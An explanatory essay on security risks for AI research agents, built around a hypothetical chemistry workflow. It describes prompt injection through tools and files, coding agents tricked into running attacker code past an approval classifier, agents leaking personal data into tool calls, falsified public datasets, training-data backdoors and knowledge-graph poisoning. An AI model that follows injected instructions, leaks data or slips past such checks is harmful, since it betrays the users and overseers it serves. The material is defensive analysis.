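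It was hard to say which piece of code was at fault. Hardy rejects the idea of making the compiler check file names, because customers had good reasons to write to other directories and someone would have to update the check for every new sensitive file. He traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using. His solution is a *capability*, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

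For the dye agent, the argument has three premises:

1. The agent has to read material that other people wrote, or it cannot do the job.
2. The agent holds authority that those people lack.
3. The agent cannot reliably tell whose wishes a piece of text expresses.

Other people can therefore use the chemist's authority by writing something the agent will read, though a model that usually recognises a stranger's instructions will only occasionally follow them. The argument also assumes that nothing between the model and the tool checks whether the chemist wants the action. Tymshare's operating system had a check at that point, but it checked the compiler's permissions, not the customer's.

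David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but that a language model is "inherently confusable", because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He also recommends that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule he takes from an online exchange between two programmers. In step 3, the other group has no rights on the chemist's computer, so under a strict reading of this rule, the agent would have none after opening their script and couldn't save the results of the analysis.

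### Four places where a tool lets others in

An agent reads a tool's description before it acts, and relies on it to decide when to call the tool. The description is usually written by whoever wrote the tool. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers altered tool documentation to influence which tool a model chose, and other research that found hidden instructions and credential theft in "skills", which are packaged extensions for agents. An MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, can also change after the user has approved it, so OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to review updates as well as new tools.

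Arguments are the values that the model fills in when it calls a tool. Tymshare's customer supplied a file name as an argument, and an agent that takes a file name from a stranger's instructions can overwrite the wrong file in the same way. Arguments also carry data out of the system to whoever runs the tool.

Tool output brings text written by strangers into an agent's context, and the harm that text can do depends on which other tools the agent has. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub. The server could read public comments, open private repositories and publish proposed changes, so a public comment could lead an agent to copy private material somewhere public. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product but cannot vet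 every combination of tools that users assemble.

Tampered code behind a tool can do harm however well the model resists hidden instructions. The script in step 3 loads packages, which load further packages, and all of them run with the account's permissions, so tampering with any one of them is enough. Datasets can carry code too. Willison, in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes Hugging Face's account of the July 2026 attack, in which a malicious dataset made the company's processing software run code. An attacker could therefore also get in through step 2 of the dye run, which looks like downloading a table of numbers.

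A chemist who runs the script by hand faces most of the same danger from the code. The agent adds to that danger because it can try many scripts in a night and may install a missing package without asking anyone.

### A security review that ran the attacker's code

Having the agent inspect the script before running it is a natural precaution at step 3, but the agent can be tricked into running malicious code during the inspection. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated this kind of attack in July 2026. They put misleading instructions into an open-source code library and asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to look for security problems in it. The instructions made running one of the library's own programs seem like a normal part of the review. The agents ran it, and the attacker's code executed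 on the user's machine.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, without added plugins or MCP servers. Both agents were in a standard mode that automatically allows commands it judges safe and asks the user about the rest. The attack got past this check, so the user was never asked for approval.

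The month before, Mozilla's 0DIN team had similarly shown that a repository with no obviously malicious code could lead Claude Code to run commands that gave an attacker remote access, according to the OECD's AI-written incident summary, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026).

Both are proofs of concept, which show that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Experts disagree about the implications of the July demonstration. The AI Now Institute advises against any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem is narrower, affecting agents that combine untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier as protection. The demonstration fits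 his view at least as well as the institute's, since it defeated a classifier and doesn't show what the same program could do on a machine with no credentials and no network. He doesn't expect better models to solve the problem, and he pointed out that the more advanced ones sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the attack and ran the program anyway.

### Which premise each defence attacks

| Defence | Premise it attacks | Research work it obstructs |
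|---|---|---|
| Restricted reading: the agent opens only approved sources | It must read what strangers wrote | Using new preprints, unfamiliar datasets and code from unknown groups |
| Least privilege: the agent gets only the permissions its task needs | It holds authority that strangers lack | Following an unexpected lead that needs another file or database |
| Isolation: code runs in a closed environment without the researcher's files or accounts | It holds authority that strangers lack | Installing packages, using the cluster, fetching data during an analysis |
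| Human approval: a person confirms each risky action | It cannot tell whose wishes a text expresses, so a person decides | Long unattended runs |

Limiting an agent to trusted sources is more practical in a company than in a laboratory. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an internal coding agent that sees only material from authors the company trusts, which is feasible when colleagues wrote most of the code. In a literature search, nearly all the authors are strangers, and even an approved website may host text from anyone.

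Least privilege can be as simple as a list of allowed actions. Tang and colleagues mention that AutoGPT, an early agent, let its coding agent read files but not write them. The chemist could give the script in step 3 one dataset to read, one folder to write to and a fixed amount of computing time. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for the task at hand, because a valid credential shows only that the agent can reach a system, not that anyone wanted it to take a particular action there. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent has permission to pay that vendor that amount, but nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract.

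Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, is hard to apply in research because nobody knows beforehand what the task will need. If an analysis points to an impurity, a chemist's agent may need the supplier's purity records, which it was not given permission to read. Either the agent has to stop and ask when this happens, or the chemist has to grant broad access at the start. Least privilege also doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions that remain, so a script that can write to the results folder can write false results there.

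Isolation, as in Coscientist's container, lets the code run but leaves little for it to steal or damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The isolated script's output also has to return to the agent's context for the analysis to be useful, and that output includes whatever the script's author put in it.

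Users accept 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone says little about how well people review them. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that they caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

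Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and cited it as a reason to make the automatic check the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through. An attacker can look for similar commands, and the AI Now attack, a month earlier, was written to pass such a check. The test is therefore good evidence that tired people are poor reviewers, but much weaker evidence that a classifier will stop a prepared attacker.

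People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A chemist could approve all six steps of the dye run at once, although the result of step 1 may change the other five. Tang and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts approve each request to a critical tool, but acknowledge that thorough checks slow the agent down. A committee might be able to review a few robot commands a day, but could hardly review every line of analysis code. Approval is also a weaker safeguard when the person relies on the agent's own explanation, which repeated the forged facts in Choi and colleagues' tests.

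### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's rule of thumb is that users should avoid giving one agent all three of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a stranger's text can lead it to fetch private data and send it out. The means of sending data is easy to overlook because any tool that makes web requests can do it, even one that only loads images.

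Meta's broader version allows an agent to have at most two of these properties in a single session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. This version covers damage as well as theft because it includes the ability to change things.

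The dye run needs all three, since the agent reads papers, uses the chemist's unpublished yields and sends commands to a robot. Meta's example of a research assistant browses the web freely but has almost no private data, which would do for step 1. For the later steps, Meta allows a one-way switch during a session. The agent could finish its searches, lose its connection to the outside and only then receive the yields. Strangers' text would still be in the context, but the agent could no longer send anything to them. It also could not go back to the literature when a yield surprised it, and a chemist may want an agent largely for that. (A search is itself outward communication. A query that names an unpublished compound tells the search company what the chemist is working on.)

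Meta points out that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against less serious results of prompt injection, which it says include false information in the agent's answer. Researchers use an agent for its answers, and a false one can waste months of work even if no files leak, so Meta's classification may be fair for a shopping assistant but not for a research agent.

### Disclosure in a call the user wanted

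An agent can also leak private data while doing an ordinary task. Suppose a hospital researcher asks an agent to compare patients' blood results, and the agent sends them to an outside statistics service. The service needs only the measurements, but if its form also has fields for age and diagnosis, the agent may fill those in too. A model without tools can repeat private details only to the user who supplied them, but a tool call sends data to another recipient, and many interfaces never show the user what was sent.

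Dong and colleagues define this kind of disclosure precisely. Let $d$ be a piece of data, $s$ its source, $p$ the purpose of the call, $r$ the recipient and $f$ a field in the call. Then

$$\text{Violation}(d,s,p,r,f) = \text{present}(d) \wedge \text{generated}(d,f) \wedge \neg\,\text{allow}(s,d,p,r,f).$$

A tool call violates the policy when the model fills a field with data from its context and the policy does not allow that data, given its source, to be sent to that recipient for that purpose in that field. Ordinary tool permissions determine only whether the agent may call the tool.

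To measure how often this happens, they gave five models an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked each to draft a neutral product offer with a tool call. The policy barred all four details from the call. In most sessions, an untrusted memo claimed that the form required them, sometimes on the authority of a compliance manager. They tested each model once at every combination of six levels of pressure and four levels of policy, which made 24 sessions per model and 120 in all.

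| What the policy told the model | Sessions that leaked, of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 66.7% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four details unless authorised | 14 | 46.7% |
| Do not send them for this purpose or to this recipient, whatever a memo claims | 8 | 26.7% |

The models leaked details in 60 sessions, including 40 of the 90 in which they had received a restriction. On average, a leaking call contained 3.25 of the four details. Under the strictest policy, neither DeepSeek model leaked, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Overall leak rates ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is probably too low, because the software could recover the arguments from only 14 of its 24 replies and counted the others as free of leaks.

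The experiment captured each proposed call on a local computer, so it measured what models tried to send, not what anyone received. It used one task and ran one session for each combination of model, pressure and policy. The policy and the memo arrived in a single labelled prompt, without the separate role markers that an agent's software normally puts around tool output, and this may have made the memo more persuasive. Nobody has shown that the rates would be the same for patient records or unpublished results. The experiment does show that telling a model to keep something private is not a dependable control.

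Dong and colleagues propose a monitor outside the model that compares every value in a tool call with a record of where that value may go. In two small checks on replayed calls, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed the three permitted ones. It recognises exact copies and registered conversions, but not paraphrases. That might be enough to protect a patient's date of birth, but an agent could still reveal an unpublished finding by telling an outside service that the yield doubles in ethanol, without copying any number from the data.

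### Are the tools themselves the problem?

Tang and colleagues claim that the challenge lies "not in the tools themselves" but in how the agent uses them. Their example of a wrong command to a robotic arm fits this claim. So do the invoice agent, whose payment tool worked correctly, and the disclosure experiment, which found leaks in half the sessions even with tools assumed to be honest. In all three cases, an agent that judged the situation better would have acted differently.

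Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the company Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. The extension did not check whether a click came from the user, so other extensions in the same browser could trigger its built-in tasks and make it read the user's email and documents. Better judgement by Claude about when to read email would not have helped much, because the request appeared to come from the user.

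A tampered package is a still clearer case, because it will copy the chemist's credentials even if the agent in step 3 chooses the right script and gives it the right data. A skilled agent that checks its tools might not notice, since the package may return good numbers while copying the credentials, and Tang and colleagues say that tools can be black boxes to the agent.

The AI Now demonstration lies between the two. The command line worked as designed and the agent misjudged what to run, but it did so because someone had written the library to mislead it.

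The source of a vulnerability affects where a laboratory should spend its effort. Tang and colleagues recommend training agents on records of how experts work, which should reduce wrong commands to a robotic arm. Against a tampered software package, the laboratory would do better to use fixed versions of its software, review updates before installing them, and run scripts where they can't access a chemist's credentials.

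## False data that carries no instructions

In step 2 of the dye run, the agent downloads a dataset of past reactions. Suppose someone has copied an accurate dataset, raised the yields for one solvent, and uploaded the copy to a public repository, where they described it as high quality. The agent finds the copy, analyses it competently and recommends that solvent. The agent did what the chemist asked at every step, and the file contained no instructions.

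An attacker can publish a falsified dataset so that research agents find it, use it and draw the attacker's conclusion. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) call this *indirect data poisoning* in *Distributed Denial of Science*. They knew of no real case, so most of the evidence comes from their own experiment. Luo and colleagues provide further evidence from a test with invented products, in which false information worked much better than planted instructions.

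### How it differs from other kinds of poisoning

Let $D$ be the honest dataset, $D'$ the falsified copy and $f$ the analysis the chemist wants. The chemist should get $f(D)$ and instead gets $f(D')$. A prompt injection changes $f$, because the agent starts doing something else. Here $f$ is right and only its input is wrong, so a detector that looks for smuggled orders has nothing to find, and a permission rule sees an ordinary download. (Forged author names and tool records also carry no orders, but they mislead the agent about who wrote something or what it has already done. A false dataset misleads it about the world.)

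Poisoned training data changes the model $\pi$ itself, before anyone uses it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* describes a simulated attack that replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more medical errors but scored as well as clean ones on the usual tests. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), researchers at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic more recently trained small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% malicious. When a file path contained a certain word, an agent built on the largest model would write a command to run the attacker's script. Further training on clean data did not remove this behaviour. The command appeared in 92.7% of tests, but each test allowed 32 tries and needed only one to produce the command, so the rate per try could be as low as 8%.

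An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for a company to train and release a model. A false dataset works as soon as a search returns it, and it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. (It may also end up in training data later, if an AI company collects it from the web.)

Some systems look up passages in a fixed collection of documents before they answer, and an attacker can poison that collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that researchers studying such attacks usually assume the attacker can add documents to the collection, which is often unrealistic when an organisation curates it. Anyone can upload a file to a public repository, but agents may never find it.

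### The experiment

Gyevnár and colleagues assume an honest scientist, an honest prompt and an untampered model. The attacker can't see the prompt or reach the agent, and has access only to the public literature and public data. One author falsified the data while another independently wrote the research prompts, none of which mentioned a dataset.

The attacker could create a new dataset to accompany a real one, add invented rows, alter existing values, and write misleading documentation. Every falsified dataset included misleading documentation, as a README file or code for loading the data.

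| Topic | What the honest data suggested | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants had not changed much | Added invented studies from after 2021, where the real data stop |
| Immigration and fertility in Europe | No strong link | Altered values to create a strong link |
| Generative AI and motivation | People who lose access to AI help feel less motivated on the next task | Raised or lowered the motivation scores |
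| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The stop rate for Black drivers was roughly steady | Added invented records from mid-2018 to 2024 |
| Safety of self-driving cars | Safer than human drivers, on raw accident counts | Invented mileage figures, relabelled accidents by severity and added fatal ones |

Each topic had two falsified versions of its dataset, which supported opposite conclusions. In the motivation and self-driving topics, one version contradicted the honest finding and the other exaggerated it. In the remaining three, where the honest data showed no clear trend or link, the two versions showed opposite trends or links. Only one version of a dataset was online at a time.

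The agents were Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received three kinds of prompt: a minimal one of a single neutral sentence, a targeted one with some direction about method, and a critical one that asked for competing theories and possible biases. With five repetitions of everything, this made

$$3 \text{ agents} \times 5 \text{ topics} \times 2 \text{ versions} \times 3 \text{ prompts} \times 5 \text{ repetitions} = 450 \text{ runs}.$$

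Gyevnár and colleagues kept the false datasets in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework to avoid exposing real researchers to them. They gave the agents a tool that searched both these and the public datasets, and that changed the label "private" to "public" before the agent read it. The agents could also use the rest of the internet, but were instructed to try this tool first.

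A run counted as a *full success* for the attacker if false statistics or a false conclusion reached the final write-up with no caveat and no sign that the agent had noticed a problem. It counted as a *partial success* if the false content reached the write-up but came with a caveat or the agent suspected an honest error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the runs, and it agreed well with a human scorer on a sample of 45 (Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

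### Finding the file and believing it

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.22% of runs. The attack succeeded fully in 49.56% and partially in another 9.78%. The agents flagged a problem with the data in 6.0%.

Since an agent has to download the file before it can believe it, the success rate among runs with a download is

$$P(\text{full success} \mid \text{download}) = \frac{0.4956}{0.8422} \approx 0.59.$$

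The agent never downloaded the file in 71 of the 450 runs, and the attack fell short of full success in 156 of the 379 runs where it did. These outcomes are weak evidence of good judgement, because the agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs. They attributed it to an error of method or reporting in 23 of those and recognised deliberate falsification in the other 4. When they rejected or qualified the data in other runs, they usually did so on ordinary grounds, such as a lack of peer review or a poor fit with the kind of analysis the prompt called for.

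Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that search may matter more than reasoning, and that much of the protection from the critical prompt came from agents not finding the file. Their figures only partly support this. Downloads fell from 90.67% with the minimal prompt to 76.67% with the critical one, while false conclusions fell from 61.33% to 26.67%. If only the downloads had changed, false conclusions would have fallen to about 52%. Most of the improvement therefore came after the download. Among runs with a download, the share with a false conclusion fell from about 68% to 35%. The critical prompt's more demanding question made agents choosier about evidence, but not noticeably better at recognising the fraud. The detection rate was 3.33% with the minimal prompt and 6.0% with the critical one, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

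| Agent | Full success for the attacker | Runs in which the agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Full success ranged by topic from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. Self-driving cars and fertility were the most resistant topics, but some of their prompts specifically asked about incompatible reporting rules or disputed causes, so the gap may have as much to do with the prompts' wording as with the subject.

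The attack was about equally effective at planting opposite conclusions. Counting partial successes, it worked in 58.22% of runs with the exaggerating version and 60.44% with the rejecting one, although with 225 runs on each side, the true gap could still be around ten points. The same models produced opposite conclusions depending on which file was online, which helps to rule out the possibility that they would have reached those conclusions without the false data.

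Finding the honest dataset as well did not always protect an agent, and sometimes the agent criticised the honest data for faults that the false README had invented. One agent wrote that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning that the researchers had published their plan beforehand, although this appeared in no document. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper cited the false dataset, when the paper cited the original.

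Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found a similar failure with articles instead of datasets. They built miniature internets about invented people and events, so that a model could not answer from memory, and put one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several independent articles supported the truth and the model could search without limit. It rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and its confidence stayed high. The six models tested are all from 2025 or earlier, but the agents in Gyevnár and colleagues' study were current in mid-2026 and also had access to the genuine data.

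The 84% figure is less reliable than the 59% because it depends on a search tool that the researchers built and told the agents to use. An unknown file on the open web might be much harder to find. Gyevnár and colleagues checked some runs without that instruction and found that the agents still looked for datasets, but this doesn't show how high a new file would rank in web search results.

A bigger question for the dye chemist is whether the result carries over to chemistry. All five topics were social questions, several of them disputed, and all the data were in tables. A model may have firmer expectations about a reaction than about callback rates, and a yield of 140% is obviously impossible. A forger would need to know more chemistry, but so would anyone trying to notice that a yield of 82% should have been 61%.

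### A persona and an audit

Gyevnár and colleagues ran another 450 trials with the minimal prompt to compare two defences. The *scientist persona* was an instruction to be honest, rigorous and critical. The *provenance audit* added five checks to this persona. The agent had to look for credible papers that used the dataset, check signs of popularity such as stars and downloads, calculate simple statistics to find anomalies, compare the dataset with others on the subject, and consider whether someone might have manipulated it. The agent then combined the results into one risk score.

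| Share of 150 runs in each column | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Full or partial success for the attacker | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |

The full success rate was 16.67% with the persona and zero with the audit. With the persona, agents mostly went on analysing the false data but drew more cautious conclusions from it, while the audit often stopped them before the analysis.

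Zero successes in 150 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and perhaps higher, because the runs used only ten falsified datasets. It is also a concern that the agent still used the data in 60 runs (40%). In 13 of those, false results reached the write-up, each time with a caveat or a suspicion of honest error. A hurried reader could miss a caveat, and so could another agent that extracts only the numbers.

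In three cases, the audit wrongly advised against using genuine datasets that contained real anomalies. Gyevnár and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of 2%. Chemists would probably accept that rate, but their data may contain more anomalies than the tables in this study, and an unusual measurement is sometimes a discovery.

The same three agents flagged a problem in 8% of runs when nobody asked them to check and in 77% when they had a list of checks. The improvement is encouraging because it shows that the agents could find much of the falsification, although they did not do so by default.

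### Forging what the audit checks

The attacker in this experiment had not prepared for an audit, but a real attacker could. Gyevnár and colleagues published the audit's instructions, so anyone can run them on a fake dataset and revise the data until it passes. Nobody has reported how the audit performs against such an attacker. Several defences against prompt injection looked excellent until attackers adapted to them, so the zero warrants only limited confidence.

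Popularity is the easiest signal to forge. Three of the four platforms include owners' downloads of their own datasets in the download counts, and fake accounts can add upvotes. Gyevnár himself told the Hungarian news site Qubit (*Magyar kutató figyelmeztet*) that the audit's dependence on such signals is a serious limitation.

Citations take more work to fake. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) cites the research-integrity investigator Elisabeth Bik, who says that researchers have already created fake books and papers to raise their citation counts on Google Scholar. A forger could likewise post a preprint that uses the false dataset. Requiring a paper in a known journal would make forgery harder, but it would also exclude most new data.

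Simple statistical checks catch careless forgeries, such as those with impossible values or numbers spread too evenly. A forger who starts with a real dataset and changes it moderately can keep the averages and ranges plausible.

Comparison with other datasets is harder to defeat, because the attacker doesn't control the honest ones. If five independent groups report yields of 60% to 65% in ethanol, a file that reports 95% will stand out. The forger could claim 66%, but that wouldn't change the chemist's decision. This check therefore limits the size of the lie as well as catching some of the liars. In the audit runs it was also the strongest predictor of a high risk score. (That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent produced the overall score from its own five checks, so the statistic mostly shows which ones it gave weight to.)

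An attacker can get around a check against other datasets in two ways. The attacker can falsify data where no honest data exist, as Gyevnár and colleagues did when they extended the hiring records past 2021 and the Philadelphia records past 2018. The attacker can also upload several false datasets that agree. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that models in a simulated social network accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of the top ten search results was a fabrication, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were.

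An audit is also out of date if the file changes afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for training data, where the content at a web address can change after the people compiling a dataset look at it and before later users download it.

Gyevnár and colleagues recommend certificates from trusted third parties. If the laboratory that measured the yields signed its file cryptographically, the agent could confirm who published it and that nobody had altered it since. An altered copy would fail the check even if it had many stars. But a signature doesn't show whether the laboratory measured honestly. It also can't help when the individual facts are true but the selection misleads, a possibility that *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) raises.

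People could still correct mistakes that get through if they knew which conclusions depended on which data. *Is AI poisoning the scientific literature?* proposes evidence databases that remove compromised studies and recalculate the results. Gyevnár doubts that investigators could always trace the damage, because researchers often don't report exactly which data they used and how.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

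The literature is open to similar attacks, and the best-measured case involves biomedical *knowledge graphs*, which are databases that software extracts from papers. The nodes are drugs, genes and diseases, and each link records a relation, such as "drug A treats disease B". Researchers use these graphs to look for new treatments. *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network* calls them a source of truth for language models because they give a model structured facts to rely on.

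In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues built a graph from 3,818,528 papers and tried to promote chosen drugs by adding one false abstract to the real ones. Their system, Scorpius, picks a link that would raise the drug's ranking without looking suspicious, has ChatGPT write an abstract that implies the link, and rewrites the result with a biomedical language model.

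It may seem odd that one paper in millions could matter. The reason lies in how the software ranks drugs. It gives each drug, relation and disease a list of numbers, $u$, $r$ and $v$, and in one of the three methods tested, the plausibility of a link is

$$s(u, r, v) = \sum_k u_k\, r_k\, v_k.$$

Training adjusts the numbers so that links in the graph score high and absent links score low. To suggest treatments for a disease, the software ranks all the drugs by $s$. A drug's rank therefore depends on the few links around it, not the total number of papers. A false link pulls the drug's numbers towards the disease, and if the drug has few other links, little pulls them back. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that rare and new drugs were easier to promote.

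Adding one false link directly to the graph raised the share of promoted drugs in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%. With Scorpius, a single false abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

A strict filter for suspicious links greatly weakened the attack but also removed many real links, which made the graph less useful. A filter built on GPT-4 let through 78.2% of the false abstracts even at a strict setting. Graphs built from peer-reviewed papers were harder to corrupt than graphs of the same size built from preprints, and larger, more varied graphs were also harder to corrupt. A chemist could restrict the agent to peer-reviewed sources, but would then learn of new results months late.

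Yang and colleagues tested a ranking system, not an agent. An agent that queried the graph would receive the ranked list, but it would not see the abstract unless it looked up the source of each link. This makes graphs a doubtful safeguard against false data elsewhere. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* proposes using graphs to screen the output of medical models, but Gyevnár and colleagues observe that the graphs come from the same literature that an attacker may have corrupted.

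### Are people any harder to fool?

Fraudulent data deceive human scientists as well. In the 1960s the tobacco company Brown & Williamson planned to create doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, and companies in several industries have since paid for research that academics published under their own names. According to the website Legal Insurrection (2026), a researcher posted preprints about bixonimania, a disease she had invented. The preprints were full of warning signs, but three researchers cited them as genuine in an article that the journal later retracted. An analysis by Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI suggests that at least tens of thousands of 2025 publications contain invalid references that AI generated and the human authors evidently did not check.

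Gyevnár and colleagues had no human comparison group, so we don't know whether a graduate student with the same prompt and search tool would have done better than the agents. The argument that agents make the problem worse has to rest on other differences between agents and human researchers.

The speed at which false data spreads is one source of vulnerability. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about his imaginary success in competitive hot-dog eating. Within a day, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating his claims as fact, but Claude was not. A subject that silly is an easy target because it has no competing sources. Still, false research used to take years to spread through journals and reviews, whereas an agent can turn a new upload into a finished analysis the same day.

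The attack is also cheap to scale, because one false dataset can mislead every agent that finds it, whereas the tobacco companies had to pay for each study. General-purpose AI tools can help with the forgery. *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (Gibney, 2026) reports a test in which Grok-3 produced material usable for fraud more than 30% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 1%.

Agents that use the same models and search engines tend to read the same sources. Zhang and colleagues gave research agents 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the agents repeatedly retrieved a few pages that anyone can edit, however the user phrased the question. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one product-comparison group. In a separate simulation with 460 questions about risky supplements, false text on a single page led agents to recommend an invented compound 10%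 of the time.

When research groups use agents that treat data the same way, they can repeat the same error, and scientists treat repeated findings as confirmation. Suppose, hypothetically, that five groups study a question and each has a 20% chance of accepting a false dataset. If they work independently, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 6%. If they all use the same agent, and it finds and treats the same file identically each time, there is a 20% chance that all five are wrong. Real agents are less consistent than this. In Gyevnár and colleagues' tests, the three agents agreed on what to flag only about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers counted a dataset as suspect if any agent had flagged it, detection with the audit rose from 77% to 96%, so a laboratory could detect considerably more false datasets by running two or three different models.

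The remaining difference between a human expert and a model is background knowledge, though there is little direct evidence about its effect. A dye chemist may know which groups have the equipment to collect data on ten thousand reactions, and would wonder why nobody mentioned such a dataset at last year's conference. Much of this knowledge is never published, so a model can't learn it from text. But a model has read far more of the published literature than any chemist, and Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents are good at finding errors in decades-old papers and reference databases.

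A chemist's knowledge helps catch false data only if the chemist knows where the data came from. A report that recommends a solvent "based on published data" gives no reason for suspicion, but a report that names the dataset, its uploader and its upload date might give one.

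## Wrong readings in a loop that chooses the next experiment

A chemist who distrusts published data can have the agent run the reaction and measure the yield. In steps 4 and 5 of the dye run, the agent sends a temperature to the robot and reads back a measurement. The measurement can be wrong even though it comes from the chemist's own laboratory, and the agent uses it to choose the next temperature.

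### How one reading affects the next

A self-driving laboratory has to interpret its measurement of a product before it chooses new conditions. King says his second robot, Eve, which screened compounds for new drugs, established the design of such laboratories.

When an agent uses its results to choose the next experiment, a wrong reading spoils one record and also influences what the agent measures next. If a chemist measures yields at ten temperatures fixed in advance and one reading is faulty, the other nine are still good. But if an agent is choosing the temperatures as it goes and reads a falsely low yield at 70 °C, it may never go back there and so never collect the data that would have exposed the mistake. A language model outside such a loop can also receive a wrong number and give a wrong reply, but the user decides what to measure next.

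Feedback also corrects mistakes, which is a major reason for having a loop. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents whose model had produced corrupted output. Depending on the model, agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls and still finished the task, for example by noticing that an intended change had not happened. The feedback in those cases was accurate, but when the readings are wrong, the agent may have nothing accurate to check its actions against.

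### A sensor error that grows with temperature

Suppose the true yield of the dye, in percent, depends on the temperature $T$ in °C as follows:

$$Y(T) = 80 - 0.02\,(T - 70)^2.$$

The best temperature is 70 °C, where the yield is 80%. The agent sees only a reading $R(T) = Y(T) + e(T)$, where $e$ is the sensor's error.

If the error is constant, say three points too high at every temperature, the curve moves up but its peak stays at 70 °C, so the agent still chooses the right temperature even though it reports the wrong yield.

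Now suppose the error is $0.4\,(T - 70)$. This might happen if solvent evaporates faster from a hotter flask and leaves the sample more concentrated. The readings become

$$R(T) = 80 + 0.4\,(T-70) - 0.02\,(T-70)^2 = 82 - 0.02\,(T-80)^2.$$

| Temperature | True yield | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 78% | 74% |
| 70 °C | 80% | 80% |
| 75 °C | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| 80 °C | 78% | 82% |
| 90 °C | 72% | 80% |

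The agent settles on 80 °C and reports a yield of 82%, although the true yield there is 78%. The readings look normal because their curve has exactly the same shape as the true one, shifted 10 °C higher in temperature and two percentage points higher in yield. The agent will also tend to spend its remaining runs around 80 °C, so it learns less about the region around the true optimum.

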